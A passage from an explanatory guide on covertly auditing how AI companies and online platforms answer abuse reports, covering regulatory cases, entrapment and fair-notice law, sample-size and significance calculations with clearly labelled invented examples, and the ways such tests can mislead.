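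The figures can still help a tester decide how many reports to send. Character.AI confirmed 5,333 reports in the three categories over 92 days, or about 58 a day. Under the 1 percent limit suggested earlier, she could send about one report every two days. This is cautious, because the company must also have received reports that it did not confirm.

Testers can check what companies tell a regulator. Character.AI and Chai told eSafety that they removed the content and banned the account when users reported images of child abuse, self-harm or pornography. That is much firmer than a promise to take "appropriate action", although a tester could never stage most of that material. eSafety did not check any of the answers. It expects companies to answer truthfully, and a company that lies to a regulator takes a bigger risk than one that exaggerates on a help page.

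The notices may also have prompted companies to make changes. Chai was among the companies that told eSafety about improvements they had made or planned, which in its case included upgrades to its system for user reports. eSafety does not describe the upgrades, so it is hard to know whether Chai now responds better when someone reports a chatbot. Chub AI withdrew from Australia. eSafety connects the withdrawal with its own inquiries, although Chub AI had blocked Australian users on 1 October, about two weeks before the notices went out.

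An authority would learn most by combining covert reports with orders to produce records. It could send 30 covert reports, wait for the deadline and then order the company to produce its records of those 30. This would expose any lost reports, which an average could conceal. GAO did something similar when it looked for its own invented complaints in the Wage and Hour Division's database.

### From a failed test to a case

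A public authority tested a technology company with covert complaints as early as 2007. Investigators working for Andrew Cuomo, then attorney general of New York, opened Facebook accounts as young teenagers and soon received sexual advances from adults. The investigators also posed as parents and complained to Facebook, which answered some complaints slowly and ignored others. Cuomo's office sent the company a subpoena, a legal order to produce evidence.

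Facebook settled that October, agreeing to start dealing with complaints about nudity or harassment within 24 hours and to tell the person who complained what it had done within 72 hours. An independent examiner would check its performance for two years. The settlement replaced a vague promise of safety with deadlines that an outsider could check, including one for the last stage of handling a complaint, reporting the outcome to the person who made it. No authority appears to have reached a similar settlement with an AI company.

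The legal theory in such cases is usually deception. Federal law lets the FTC act against a company whose statement is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. If a company says it reviews every report but deletes a third of them unread, its statement is false. A covert test alone would rarely prove that, but it could give the FTC a good reason to demand the company's records.

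Two recent cases show that the FTC applies this theory to promises about abuse:

- In October 2026 the FTC (2026) sued the operator of a service for victims of sextortion, which is blackmail with intimate images. It alleges that the operator misled customers into believing that it would identify the criminals and end the attacks. A federal court temporarily halted the business.
- In September 2025 the FTC settled with Aylo, the owner of Pornhub, which it had accused of deceiving users about its efforts against child abuse material.

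The first company sold help, so its customers clearly relied on the promise. It would be harder to show that someone who fills in OpenAI's free reporting form made a decision because of what the page promised, though a parent who lets a child use ChatGPT because of its safety features probably did.

A settlement can also put prosecutions at risk. In Techdirt's *The Trump FTC's War On Porn* (2025), Riana Pfefferkorn argues that the Aylo agreement could let people accused of child abuse offences go free. She warns that if the government orders a platform to search for child abuse material, a court may treat the platform as acting for the government and exclude evidence it found without a warrant. An order to answer reports on time carries much less of this risk than an order to scan everything.

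Under the Take It Down Act, the FTC does not have to prove deception, because missing the 48-hour removal deadline is itself a violation. Newsroom America reports that the agency sent warning letters to a dozen websites around when the rule took effect in May 2026. The letters went further than the reminders it had sent earlier to 15 large companies. In the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), published in September, the agency was still asking victims to report platforms that had missed the deadline. It does not appear to have announced a court case under the 48-hour rule by early December.

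Covert tests would be of limited help in enforcing that law, because a request in an invented woman's name is invalid even if a public authority makes it. The FTC will probably have to build its cases from real complaints and the platforms' records.

States have their own consumer laws, and some are using them against AI companies. In November 2026 Oregon sued OpenAI for allegedly endangering children and misleading parents about ChatGPT's safety, according to Newsroom America. Oregon and Virginia also sued over sexualised images of children that Grok had created. CCDH says its earlier study of ChatGPT, *Fake Friend*, is helping Oregon's case and that Virginia is also using CCDH's research.

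That is the group's own account of its influence. Neither state has to rely on CCDH's data alone to prove its case. A state can repeat a test with its own investigators or demand the company's records on the accounts CCDH used. Private testers should therefore keep the original emails, dates and account names, even if they publish only a percentage.

In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram had made it too hard to report illegal content, with unnecessary steps and confusing design. Anyone with an account could have checked the reporting menus, but the Commission could also threaten Meta with a fine of up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual revenue.

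### Fair notice and entrapment

A company that fails a covert test may say that the authority set a trap. In American law, entrapment is a defence when officials persuade someone to commit a crime he was not already inclined to commit, but it is of little use in a civil case about a broken promise. English judges ask whether officers did more than offer an ordinary opportunity to break the law. In *Nottingham City Council v Amin* (1999), two plain-clothes officers flagged down a taxi in an area where the driver had no licence to pick people up. He took them to their destination, and the court allowed their evidence because they had behaved like ordinary passengers.

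Someone who reports a real violation through the usual form also behaves like any other customer, and she writes nothing that encourages the company to ignore her report. The objection is stronger when the test itself causes the failure, for example when an invented victim fails an identity check.

Companies also object to being tested without warning. GAO does not warn the agencies it tests, for good reason. When it described its methods to Congress in 2007, there were concerns that managers at the Transportation Security Administration, which runs US airport security checks, were leaking the dates of covert tests to their screeners. The FCA's approach is a reasonable compromise. It tells firms in its handbook that it uses mystery shoppers and may rely on their findings in enforcement, but it doesn't tell a firm when the shoppers will come.

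The complaint is fairer when a company could not have known what standard it had to meet, for example if OpenAI promises only to confirm receipt of a report and an authority later decides that 24 hours was the limit. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), a federal appeals court threw out an order requiring a medical laboratory to have "reasonable" data security because the order did not explain what the laboratory had to do. An order to handle abuse reports reasonably could fail in the same way. The deadlines in Facebook's 2007 settlement would not have had that problem.

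A company should also see the evidence before an authority punishes it. Under Article 18 of Regulation 2019/1020, a company normally gets at least 10 working days to respond before a market surveillance authority takes a measure against it. In its response, it can show that a confirmation went to a spam folder or that a reviewer acted without telling anyone. It may also say, as all four developers told GAO, that it has improved since the test. The authority can check that claim by sending another set of reports before it decides on a penalty.

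## How many reports to send and how to calculate the result

An authority that tests a company again after a failure needs to send enough reports to tell a real improvement from luck. If OpenAI answered one of 20 reports this year and four of 20 next year, it might have changed nothing, because a gap that size often arises by chance.

### What one reply in 20 can show

CCDH received one reply to its 20 reports, a rate of 5 percent. The true rate, the share OpenAI would answer of a very large number of similar reports, could be quite different. A 95 percent confidence interval is a range of possible true rates that fit the result reasonably well. If many testers calculated such intervals, at least 95 percent of the intervals would contain the true rate.

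| Test | Result | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| CCDH's reports to OpenAI | 1 reply to 20 reports | 0.1% to 25% |
| GAO's complaints to the Wage and Hour Division | 1 of 10 properly investigated | 0.3% to 45% |
| Michigan team's nudity reports to X | 0 of 25 removed | 0% to 14% |

The upper end of the interval for CCDH is 25 percent. If OpenAI really answered that share of such reports, a test of 20 would get one reply or none only about 2.5 percent of the time, and higher rates would make so few replies even less likely. The lower end is the rate at which getting at least one reply would be equally unlikely.

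GAO sent only ten complaints, but even at the top of the interval, the division would mishandle more than half of complaints like these. Ten complaints are too few to distinguish an office that handles one complaint in 100 properly from one that handles one in three.

*Statistical primer* (Hickey, Grant and colleagues, 2018) gives a simpler formula for the interval: the rate plus or minus 1.96 × √(rate × (1 − rate) ÷ number of reports). It works badly for small tests with extreme results. For CCDH it gives a range from −5 to 15 percent, and for the nudity reports it gives exactly zero, which wrongly implies that 25 reports leave no uncertainty. Free software can calculate the exact interval. For larger tests, the margin of error is at most about 1 ÷ √(number of reports), so 100 reports give a rate to within 10 percentage points and 400 to within five.

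### When 25 reports count as five

All these intervals assume that the company decides on each report separately. X probably did not do so in the Michigan audit, where it handled copies of the same woman's picture in batches.

This matters for the p-value, which is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the reporting route made no difference. Researchers often treat a p-value below 0.05 as good evidence of a difference. The result depends heavily on what they count:

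| What the tester counts | Comparison | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 25 against 25 | 0.00000000000002 |
| Accounts that posted the pictures | 5 against 5 | 0.008 |
| Invented women | 5 matched pairs | 0.06 |

There are 252 ways to divide ten accounts into two groups of five. Only two would put all the accounts that lost their pictures in one group, so the probability of this happening in a random division is about 0.008 (2 ÷ 252). However, each account carried pictures of the same five women, so one decision about a woman could have affected five accounts.

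Counting women is therefore more cautious. For each of the five women, X removed the copies in the copyright group and left up those in the nudity group. If the route made no difference, this would be like tossing five coins and getting the same side every time, which has a probability of 2 ÷ 32, or about 0.06. This is an exact sign test. That p-value is the lowest possible with five women, but a sixth woman with the same outcome would have lowered it to 0.03.

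The gap between the two routes is still large under this stricter count, because X removed five out of five through one route and none out of five through the other. The exact rates are uncertain, however. Five out of five gives an interval from 48 to 100 percent, and none out of five gives 0 to 52 percent, so X might remove only about half of the pictures that people report through the more successful route.

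The average removal time also becomes less certain. Qiwei and colleagues report averages of 24.2, 22.6, 22.0, 19.4 and 13.3 hours for the five pictures. Treating the 25 removals as independent gives an interval of about 18.7 to 21.9 hours for the true average. Treating each picture's average as one observation widens the interval to about 15.0 to 25.6 hours.

Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, explains how to adjust for such clusters, which in his field are usually herds. The tester divides the number of reports by the design effect:

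D = 1 + (b − 1) × ρ

Here b is the number of reports in each cluster, and ρ (rho) measures how similar the outcomes within a cluster are. It ranges from 0, when they are no more alike than the outcomes of any other reports, to 1, when they are identical.

CCDH sent all 20 reports from one account, so b is 20. If ρ were 0.1, the 20 reports would be equivalent to about seven independent ones, and if ρ were 0.5, about two. If ρ were 1, they would be equivalent to a single report. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* points out that there is no advantage in measuring identical members of a cluster more than once. If OpenAI merged the reports into one case and answered it, the result would be one reply out of one, with an interval from 2.5 to 100 percent, so we would learn almost nothing.

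Stevenson says that values of ρ above 0.4 are uncommon in his field, but ρ may be much higher for reports of abuse. *Tickets to Hide* (Bijmans, van Eeten and van Wegberg, 2026) studied 1.3 million abuse reports from the seized records of a web hosting company. Whether the company notified its client depended strongly on who had complained and about what. Its mailboxes had folders for particular senders, and some folder names began with "ignore". This company had a bad reputation, so an AI company may behave better, but any company that sorts reports by sender will tend to treat one sender's reports alike.

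It is best to avoid clusters from the start. *A Discrimination Report Card* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2023) describes a test that sent about 84,000 invented job applications to large American employers. Each vacancy at a firm was in a different county, so one manager was less likely to handle several vacancies. No two applicants to the same firm shared a phone number or email address.

### Choosing the number of reports

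To compare two routes, a tester first decides how large a difference she wants to be able to find. She also chooses the power, which is the probability of finding a difference of that size if it exists. Many researchers choose 80 percent. Hickey and colleagues give this formula for the number of reports in each group:

n = [1.96 × √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.842 × √(p(1 − p) + q(1 − q))]² ÷ (p − q)²

The two success rates are p and q, and m is their average. 1.96 corresponds to a p-value threshold of 0.05, and 0.842 corresponds to 80 percent power.

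Suppose a company answers 90 percent of reports sent through one form and 60 percent through another. Then m is 0.75, and the formula gives [1.96 × 0.612 + 0.842 × 0.574]² ÷ 0.09 = 31.5, so the tester needs 32 reports per group. If the reports come in clusters of five with a ρ of 0.5, the design effect is 3 and she needs 96 per group, which rounds up to 100 to fill 20 clusters.

| True rates | Independent reports per group | Clusters of five, ρ = 0.5 |
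|---|---|---|
| 90% and 30% | 10 | 30 |
| 90% and 60% | 32 | 96 |
| 90% and 75% | 100 | 300 |
| 90% and 80% | About 200 | About 600 |

A covert test of one company can detect only large differences, because halving the difference to be detected roughly triples or quadruples the number of reports needed. In a worked example in *Outcome measurements in orthopedic*, detecting a difference between rates of 5 and 10 percent takes 433 patients per group, and nobody should send an abuse desk that many invented complaints.

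If the tester cannot send enough reports, Hickey and colleagues suggest calculating the test's power with the number she can send. The test of legal and general forms described earlier had 20 reports per group. If the matching is ignored, it would have about a 60 percent chance of detecting a difference between 90 and 60 percent.

Checking the power of a finished study that found no effect is also useful. Çetin and colleagues, who found no effect of the sender's reputation, planned for 80 websites per sender and calculated that this would reveal a difference of 0.84 days in average cleanup time. But they assumed a standard deviation (a measure of how widely the times vary) of 5.65 days, for which the usual formula gives a detectable difference of about 2.9 days. A well-known sender may therefore still shorten cleanup by a day or two. Neither of the study's two waves reached the planned size.

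### Showing that failures are rare

A company might claim that it answers more than 90 percent of reports. A tester can support this claim at 95 percent confidence by sending 29 reports, if the company answers them all. If the company's true answer rate were 90 percent, the probability that it would answer all 29 would be 0.9²⁹, or 4.7 percent. With 28 reports, the probability would be 5.2 percent, just above the 5 percent limit.

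*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends an exact calculation of this kind over the common "rule of three", which divides 3 by the number of reports, because the exact method works for any confidence level. For 99 percent confidence, the tester needs 44 reports without a failure. The intervals given earlier are slightly wider because they divide the allowed error between both ends, while this calculation puts it all on one side.

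Even a company that answers 95 percent of reports has only a 23 percent chance of answering 29 in a row, so a single failure does not show that the company answers fewer than 90 percent. A tester who wants to allow one failure needs 46 reports, and should choose that number before starting.

### McNemar's test for matched pairs

When each report has a match, a tester can learn more by comparing the two members of each pair than by comparing the groups' totals. Suppose she reports 40 matched adverts through a legal form and a general one, with these invented results:

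| | General form: removed | General form: still online |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form: removed | 18 | 10 |
| Legal form: still online | 2 | 10 |

The company removed 28 adverts after legal reports and 20 after general ones. Comparing those totals as separate groups gives a p-value of 0.07. McNemar's test ignores the 28 pairs in which both adverts met the same fate, since they do not show which form works better. Of the other 12, ten favoured the legal form and two the general one. The simplest version of the test divides the difference by the square root of the sum:

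z = (10 − 2) ÷ √12 = 2.31

This gives a p-value of 0.02. Matching makes the evidence stronger here because some adverts were probably easy to judge and others hard, whichever form the tester used.

In *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) compared five versions of the test in 9,595 scenarios with no true difference. The traditional exact version was too cautious, which makes it more likely to miss a real difference. They recommend the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value. It never exceeded the 5 percent limit on false alarms in their scenarios.

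For the five women in the Michigan audit, the exact version gives a p-value of 0.06 and the mid-p version gives 0.03. A tester who chose between them after seeing the data could report whichever conclusion she preferred.

### Time to a response

An average response time leaves out the reports that nobody answered. In this invented test of ten reports, the company sent four replies, on days 1, 1, 3 and 8. The average of 3.25 days makes the company look prompt, even though six reports got no reply. A survival curve includes those six because it tracks the share of reports still waiting.

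| Day | Waiting | What happened | Share still waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 replies | 80% |
| 3 | 8 | 1 reply | 80% × 7/8 = 70% |
| 5 | 7 | Tester withdrew one report | 70% |
| 8 | 6 | 1 reply | 70% × 5/6 = 58% |
| 21 | 5 | Test ended | 58% |

The withdrawn report counts as unanswered until day 5 and is excluded after that, because nobody knows when the company would have answered it. Statisticians call such a report censored. The five unanswered reports are censored on day 21, when the test ended. More than half of the reports were still unanswered then, so the median response time was more than 21 days.

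For the Michigan audit, the curve for the copyright reports would fall from 100 percent to zero between hours 13 and 25, while the curve for the nudity reports would stay at 100 percent for three weeks. A log-rank test can compare two such curves, but the usual version assumes independent reports, so the tester has to allow for clusters.

A test of report handling should measure response time from when the report is sent, although the harm to the victim usually began earlier. The median times for acting on content that platforms publish under the EU's Digital Services Act have the same limit. According to *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (2025), they run only from the notice to the removal, so they omit the time the content was online before anyone reported it.

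### Scoring the replies fairly

Before sending any reports, the tester can file her scoring rules, the number of reports and the statistical test with a public registry such as the Open Science Framework. The registry records the date and can keep the plan private until the test ends. She should also specify in the plan what she will count, such as reports or senders. If a form rejects a report, she should count it as unanswered, because a real victim would have been stuck there too.

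Two people should score each reply separately, without knowing which group it belongs to. A colleague can first remove the form's name, the case number and any mention of a law. A third person settles any disagreements between the scorers.

Simple agreement can look better than it is, because two people who mark most replies "kept" will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

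Suppose two scorers check whether 50 replies state a decision. Both answer yes for 30 and no for 12, and they split on the other eight, with each answering yes for four. They therefore agree on 84 percent of the replies. Each answered yes 68 percent of the time, so chance alone would produce 56 percent agreement. This gives a kappa of 0.63, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. That is fairly good, but with eight disagreements in 50, the definition of a decision probably needs more work. The scorers should practise on trial replies and fix such problems before the real ones arrive.

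### Ranking several companies

A tester who makes many comparisons will eventually mistake chance variation for a real difference. With three independent tests at the 0.05 threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14 percent. Holm's method corrects for this by making the threshold stricter. The smallest of the three p-values must be below 0.05 ÷ 3, or 0.017, the next below 0.025 and the last below 0.05. The tester checks them in that order and stops at the first one that isn't below its threshold.

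Ranking companies needs even more caution. Kline and colleagues graded 97 employers by how much more often each contacted applicants with distinctively white names than those with distinctively Black names. They placed one firm below another only if they were confident enough of the order. Their rule adds λ points (lambda, between 0 and 1) for a correct ordering and subtracts one point for a wrong one, so ranking a single pair raises the expected score only when the probability of being right exceeds 1 ÷ (1 + λ). They set λ at 0.25, which requires 80 percent confidence.

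The experiment sent up to 1,000 applications to each firm, but this method sorted the firms into only three grades, or four when it also used information about each firm's industry. The four-grade version was expected to put about 5 percent of pairs of firms in the wrong order. Sixty reports per company are therefore too few to justify publishing a ranking that gives each company a separate place.

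### A plan for three companies and two routes

All the companies, people and results in this plan are invented. Companies A, B and C prohibit their chatbots from writing essays that students will hand in for a grade. Each promises that when someone reports an answer, it will tell them what it decided. The testers want to know whether reporting an answer through the menu beside it works as well as using the web form.

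The testers recruit 60 adult volunteers, who use their own names and accounts, and arrange them in 30 pairs. Both members of a pair ask for the same essay. If a chatbot refuses, they move to the next topic on a registered list. The testers draw lots to decide which member reports the answer through the menu and which uses the web form. Each volunteer sends only one report to each company.

The testers want 80 percent power to detect a difference between rates of 90 and 50 percent. Because they will make three comparisons, they replace 1.96 in the formula with 2.394, which matches Holm's strictest threshold. This gives 27 reports per route, which they raise to 30 (27 ÷ 0.9) to allow for one in ten pairs dropping out. The formula assumes separate groups rather than pairs, but it is a reasonable guide here.

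Each company receives 60 reports, with no more than one a day, for a total of 180.

| Week | Work |
|---|---|
| 1–3 | Save the companies' promises, register the plan, send two trial reports to each company |
| 4–15 | Send five reports a week to each company |
| 16–17 | Wait for the last reports to reach the limit of 10 business days |
| 18 | Score the replies without knowing the route |
| 19–20 | Send the companies the results and invite a response |
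| 21 | Publish |

The volunteers withdraw each report once its time limit has passed. If a company changes its form during the test, the testers note the date and separately analyse the reports sent before and after that date.

**Invented results: volunteers who received a decision within 10 business days**

| Company | Web form | Menu | Pairs where only the form worked | Pairs where only the menu worked | Mid-p value | Below Holm's threshold? |
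|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 27 of 30 | 15 of 30 | 13 | 1 | 0.001 | Yes |
| B | 24 of 30 | 18 of 30 | 8 | 2 | 0.065 | No |
| C | 10 of 30 | 4 of 30 | 7 | 1 | 0.039 | No |

The testers can say that Company A's web form works better than its menu. Company C's p-value would pass if it were the only one tested, but as the second smallest it has to be below 0.025, which it is not. The results don't show that B and C treat both routes equally. The form did better by 20 percentage points at both companies, and the test was designed to find gaps of 40, so it could miss a gap of that size.

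On the web form alone, Company C clearly did worse than B (10 decisions against 24, p ≈ 0.0006). A and B are too close to rank, so the testers should give them the same grade. They should not certify that A meets a 90 percent standard, because the confidence interval for 27 out of 30 runs from 73 to 98 percent.

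## What a test result can get wrong

Sending more reports reduces the effect of chance, but it cannot correct a mistake in the test's design. If a company's replies all go to the tester's spam folder and nobody checks it, she will record a reply rate of zero whether she sends 20 reports or 2,000.

### Errors in both directions

| Error | Company looks | What the tester can do |
|---|---|---|
| The company acts without telling the reporter | Worse | Own the reported account and compare it with similar accounts that nobody reports |
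| Privacy law limits what the company can tell her | Worse | Score "we reviewed your report" separately from news of a penalty |
| The report is too thin to act on | Worse | Ask an outsider to decide the case from the report alone before sending it |
| A spam filter catches the reply | Worse | Check the spam folder and use several email providers |
| Reviewers rightly put a minor report last | Worse | Wait longer and compare only reports of similar severity |
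| An automatic acknowledgement counts as a response | Better | Score the receipt, signs of a review and the decision separately |
| Staff recognise the testers and take special care | Better | Compare the test reports with those of real users |
| The test contains only easy cases | Better | Add harder cases on which outside reviewers agree |
| The company removes one item but leaves the account active | Better | Record what happens to both |

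A company can tell the person who filed a report that it has finished its review without revealing anything about the account's owner, so privacy law doesn't excuse complete silence. The company may have good reason not to disclose a ban, because a ban is personal information about the owner. But if the report is about illegal content, Article 16 of the Digital Services Act requires the company to tell the person who filed it what it decided.

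An account that stays active is also hard to interpret. OpenAI may disable a shared link or remove a GPT from its store while leaving the user's account open, and an automated system warns users who accumulate violations. Disabling the link and leaving the account open may therefore be the correct response to a first offence. A tester who owns the account can commit a second mild violation and see whether the penalty increases.

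Outsiders will find it difficult to tell whether a company has recognised a test. If it answers three of the first 15 test reports and 14 of the last 15, it may have noticed the test, or it may have repaired its reporting form. Reports from real users in the same weeks can help to show which happened. If those users still get no answer, the company has probably recognised the testers.

### What CCDH's result supports

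CCDH counted emails, so its result supports a claim about emails. It does not show whether anyone reviewed the reported answers.

A company that sends one email in response to 20 reports might review every report but rarely write back, or it might delete most of them unread. The number of replies isn't evidence for one explanation over the other.

OpenAI also says in its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* that it closed some reports without further action after finding that the content did not break the law or its terms. A reviewer may have closed some of CCDH's reports for the same reason.

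Some replies may have gone to spam. CCDH describes monitoring Mimi's inbox but does not mention her spam folder. OpenAI's help page *Oops! You do not have an account because it has been deleted* advises people who cannot log in to check their spam folder too for the company's message.

The count could also overstate how responsive OpenAI was. Its one reply was so vague that a tester who counted only substantive replies would have scored the company zero out of 20.

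Evidence from larger platforms makes it somewhat more plausible that a company acts on a report without telling the person who made it. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to have a yearly outside audit, and the auditors can examine internal records. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares two years of these audits. The share of negative opinions rose from 15 to 43 percent for how platforms tell reporters their decisions, but fell from 36 to 14 percent for how they process the reports. Several platforms apparently handled reports well enough to satisfy an auditor but did not inform people properly.

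These figures are a rough guide at best. Platforms pay their own auditors, and four platforms had their first audit in the second year. A platform could also get a negative opinion for sending a decision without explaining how to challenge it, so the 43 percent does not measure only failures to reply. ChatGPT was not yet subject to these audits.

### When an account or a chat disappears

A tester can misread what happens to a reported account even if she or a colleague owns it. Suppose she reports her colleague's account and four days later he cannot log in. OpenAI shows the same login message whether it deactivated the account or the user deleted it, so the message does not prove that OpenAI acted on her report. Even if OpenAI did deactivate the account, it may have done so because the owner did not complete an identity check.

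Companies sometimes suspend accounts by mistake. According to Pulsetic's *ChatGPT Status · History · Incident #4326* (2026), a copy of OpenAI's status notices, a fault on 5 June 2026 caused some accounts to be "incorrectly suspended". OpenAI marked the problem as resolved in under three hours. In *Account Deactivated*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a reply apparently from support staff confirms that a known issue wrongly deactivated some accounts.

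Even with a written explanation from the company, a tester may not know how to score a result. In another *Account Deactivated* thread, a user says that OpenAI first told him the deactivation was an error and promised to restore his access. He says he was still locked out when a second message upheld a "warning". If this is accurate, a tester in his position could have scored the same event as a fault, a warning or a ban. Bloomberg Government reports that Doe's complaint describes a reversal in the other direction, in which a member of OpenAI's safety team decided that suspending her stalker's account had been a mistake.

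Testers can also cause a suspension themselves. Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* lists creating an account from an unsupported location as one reason for a ban. A tester who uses a VPN might be banned under that rule and think her report caused it.

Missing chats are also ambiguous evidence of enforcement. OpenAI's *Some ChatGPT users may be experiencing issues with loading conversations* (2026) records a fault on 7 February that had nothing to do with enforcement. A user who posted *Help* on the company's forum had lost a large part of a conversation, although the search bar still found messages from it. In the Reddit posts that *Technically Love* (2026) analyses, users of AI companion apps complained of deleted chats and "shadow bans", restrictions that a company imposes without telling the user. They often did not understand the moderation rules and could not reach the company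 to ask.

The opposite mistake is to see no change and assume that the company did nothing. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (2026) compares the terms of six AI services and finds no clear criteria for when a violation leads to suspension rather than termination. Anthropic's terms for Claude also allow the company to degrade the service, but they don't explain what that means. In June 2026 Anthropic said it would start telling users when it rejected or downgraded a request over national security concerns, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*. Until then, an account owner might not have noticed a downgrade.

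The best protection against a misleading result is a comparison group of accounts with the same history that nobody reports. If the company suspends eight of 20 reported accounts and seven of 20 unreported ones, the reports probably made little difference. The tester should also save a copy of every chat and check the company's status page daily.

### Hidden differences between matched reports

A paired audit can mislead even when the two reports contain the same words. The economists Heckman and Siegelman made this criticism of hiring tests in 1993. *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies* (Neumark, 2012) explains why it applies to written applications as well as to actors who attend interviews.

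A hiring test can find a gap between two groups even when the employer applies the same standard to everyone. He cannot learn everything about an applicant from a CV, so he has to guess the rest. Suppose he expects the two groups to have the same unseen ability on average, but thinks it varies more in one of them. If the CVs are weak, only applicants with exceptional unseen ability are worth interviewing, and he expects more of them in the more varied group, so that group gets more interviews. If the CVs are strong, he only needs to avoid exceptionally bad applicants, and he expects more of those in the more varied group too, so it gets fewer interviews.

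Something similar could happen when a charity and private people report abuse. Reviewers may know that the charity's reports are usually about as serious as they look, while some private people exaggerate and others leave out the worst part. Adapted to reports, Neumark's model gives the probability that a reviewer acts as:

P = Φ((x + g − c) ÷ s)

Here x is the strength of the report as written, c is the threshold for action, s is the spread of what the reviewer cannot see, and g is any bonus or penalty for the sender. The function Φ uses the normal curve to turn a score into a probability.

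Suppose s is 1 for the charity and 2 for private people, and neither gets a bonus or penalty. If the written report is one unit below the threshold, reviewers act on 16 percent of the charity's reports and 31 percent of the private ones. If it is one unit above, they act on 84 percent and 69 percent. A test that used the weaker report would seem to show a bias against charities, and one that used the stronger report would seem to show a bias against private people.

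Unequal spread can also hide a real bias. If private people now get a penalty of one unit, the results are:

| Report | Charity | Private person |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 16% | 16% |
| Strong | 84% | 50% |

A tester who sent only weak reports would conclude that the company treated both senders equally.

Neumark's correction uses both rows. On the normal curve, 16, 50 and 84 percent correspond to scores of −1, 0 and 1. Strengthening the report raises the charity's score by two units but the private person's by only one, which implies that the unseen part varies twice as much for private people. Doubling the private person's scores gives −2 and 0, each one unit below the charity's score for the same report, so the penalty is one unit.

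This method works only if stronger evidence matters equally to reviewers whoever sends it. If reviewers distrust a private person's screenshots, a tester using the method will mistake that distrust for a wider spread in the unseen part. A tester who varies several features, such as screenshots, dates and links, can check whether their effects are all weaker for private people by the same ratio. The method also assumes that the unseen part follows a normal distribution.

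The correction can change a study's conclusion. Neumark and Rich (2019), in *Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?*, applied it to the ten studies they found with suitable data. The estimates of housing discrimination held up, but just over half of the estimates for jobs fell to near zero, lost statistical significance or changed sign.

For reports to an AI company, the criticism matters most when a test compares senders and a reviewer decides whether to act. It doesn't apply to automatic receipts, because nobody judges the report. It is also less of a problem for response times, since Neumark notes that discrimination is easier to identify when the outcome is continuous, such as a price.

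Some gaps are too large for unequal spread alone to explain. In this model, a report above the threshold has a better than even chance of being acted on with either sender, and a report below it has a worse than even chance, so unequal spread cannot put one group above 50 percent and the other below. In the Michigan audit, X removed every picture reported through the copyright form and none reported as nudity, so unequal spread alone would not explain the gap.

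Most testers couldn't send one company enough reports to use the full correction. But they can still send both weak and strong reports to see whether a gap depends on the strength of the evidence.

### How far a result carries

CCDH tested one company, in one language, on one day. We can infer little from the result about how OpenAI handles a stalking victim's letter, and nothing about Anthropic or Google.

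Language may matter even when a company accepts reports from any country. OpenAI asks people in the EU to write in English. If they use another language, it translates the message internally and answers in English. A Maltese speaker could get a quick decision that she cannot read, so a tester should record the language of each reply.

Test results also go out of date quickly because the companies change. Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) lists 1.1 million banned accounts, 36,000 appeals and 1,500 successful appeals for the second half of 2024. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million bans, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 successful appeals for the first half of 2026. Appeals grew elevenfold in 18 months, and the share that succeeded rose from about 4 to 11 percent. A 2024 test of Anthropic's appeals process would be a poor guide to how it works today.

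Several small tests are more useful than one large one for following a company over time. For example, sending OpenAI 20 reports before the EU's stricter rules for ChatGPT apply and 20 more a few months afterwards would help show whether anything changed, though only a large change would be distinguishable from chance.

### Training to the test

A company that knows how testers score it can improve its score without improving how it reviews reports. The auditors whose work KPMG compared recommended that platforms automate their notifications. If OpenAI did this, a repeat of CCDH's test might find 20 replies to 20 reports, even if nobody read more reports than before. The change would still help people a little by confirming that their message had arrived.

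A tester can learn more by sending two reports that look alike but deserve different answers. In one, a character uses a volunteer's name and photo and claims to be her. In the other, the character only has the same first name, and the volunteer asks whether that breaks the rules. Software that removes everything, or sends everyone the same reply, will get one of them wrong.

Debriefing makes the next test harder, because the company could use the list of test reports to train its staff or a classifier to recognise similar ones. The tester should use new people, texts and email accounts each time, and publish her method without the exact messages.

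Testers should vary the kind of problem they report. If every test concerns impersonation, a company may move its best reviewers to impersonation cases. Victims of impersonation would get better help, but people who report harassment could wait longer.

### What other evidence can add

Transparency reports cover far more cases than a covert test, but they can be unreliable. EU platforms must submit their moderation decisions to a public database and publish totals in separate reports. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared the two sources for eight platforms in the second half of 2025.

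| Platform | Actions after ordinary notices, in its report | In the database |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 155,213 | 186,213 |
| Snapchat | 2,961 | 1,755,538 |
| X | 388,095 | None |
| YouTube | 418,761 | 210,933 |

The two columns should describe the same activity, but Snapchat's figures differ by a factor of nearly 600. A tester measuring how often it acts on reports would therefore get a very different answer from each source. Snapchat's auditor had given it no negative opinions for 2024/2025, so a good audit result does not guarantee consistent figures.

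OpenAI calculates the median response time for a category from the medians of its subcategories, regardless of how many reports each contains. If one subcategory had 1,000 reports with a median of 90 hours and another had three with a median of two hours, OpenAI would report a median of 46 hours for the category. The company also includes warnings in its suspension total, which therefore overstates how many people lost access. Anthropic's main page of enforcement figures doesn't include a total for user reports.

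People making real reports can reveal problems that testers would not think to look for. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) sorts complaints about AI from social media and finds some from users who lost their accounts and could not reach a human to appeal. Such posts cannot show how often these problems occur, because people who got a quick answer have little reason to post about it.

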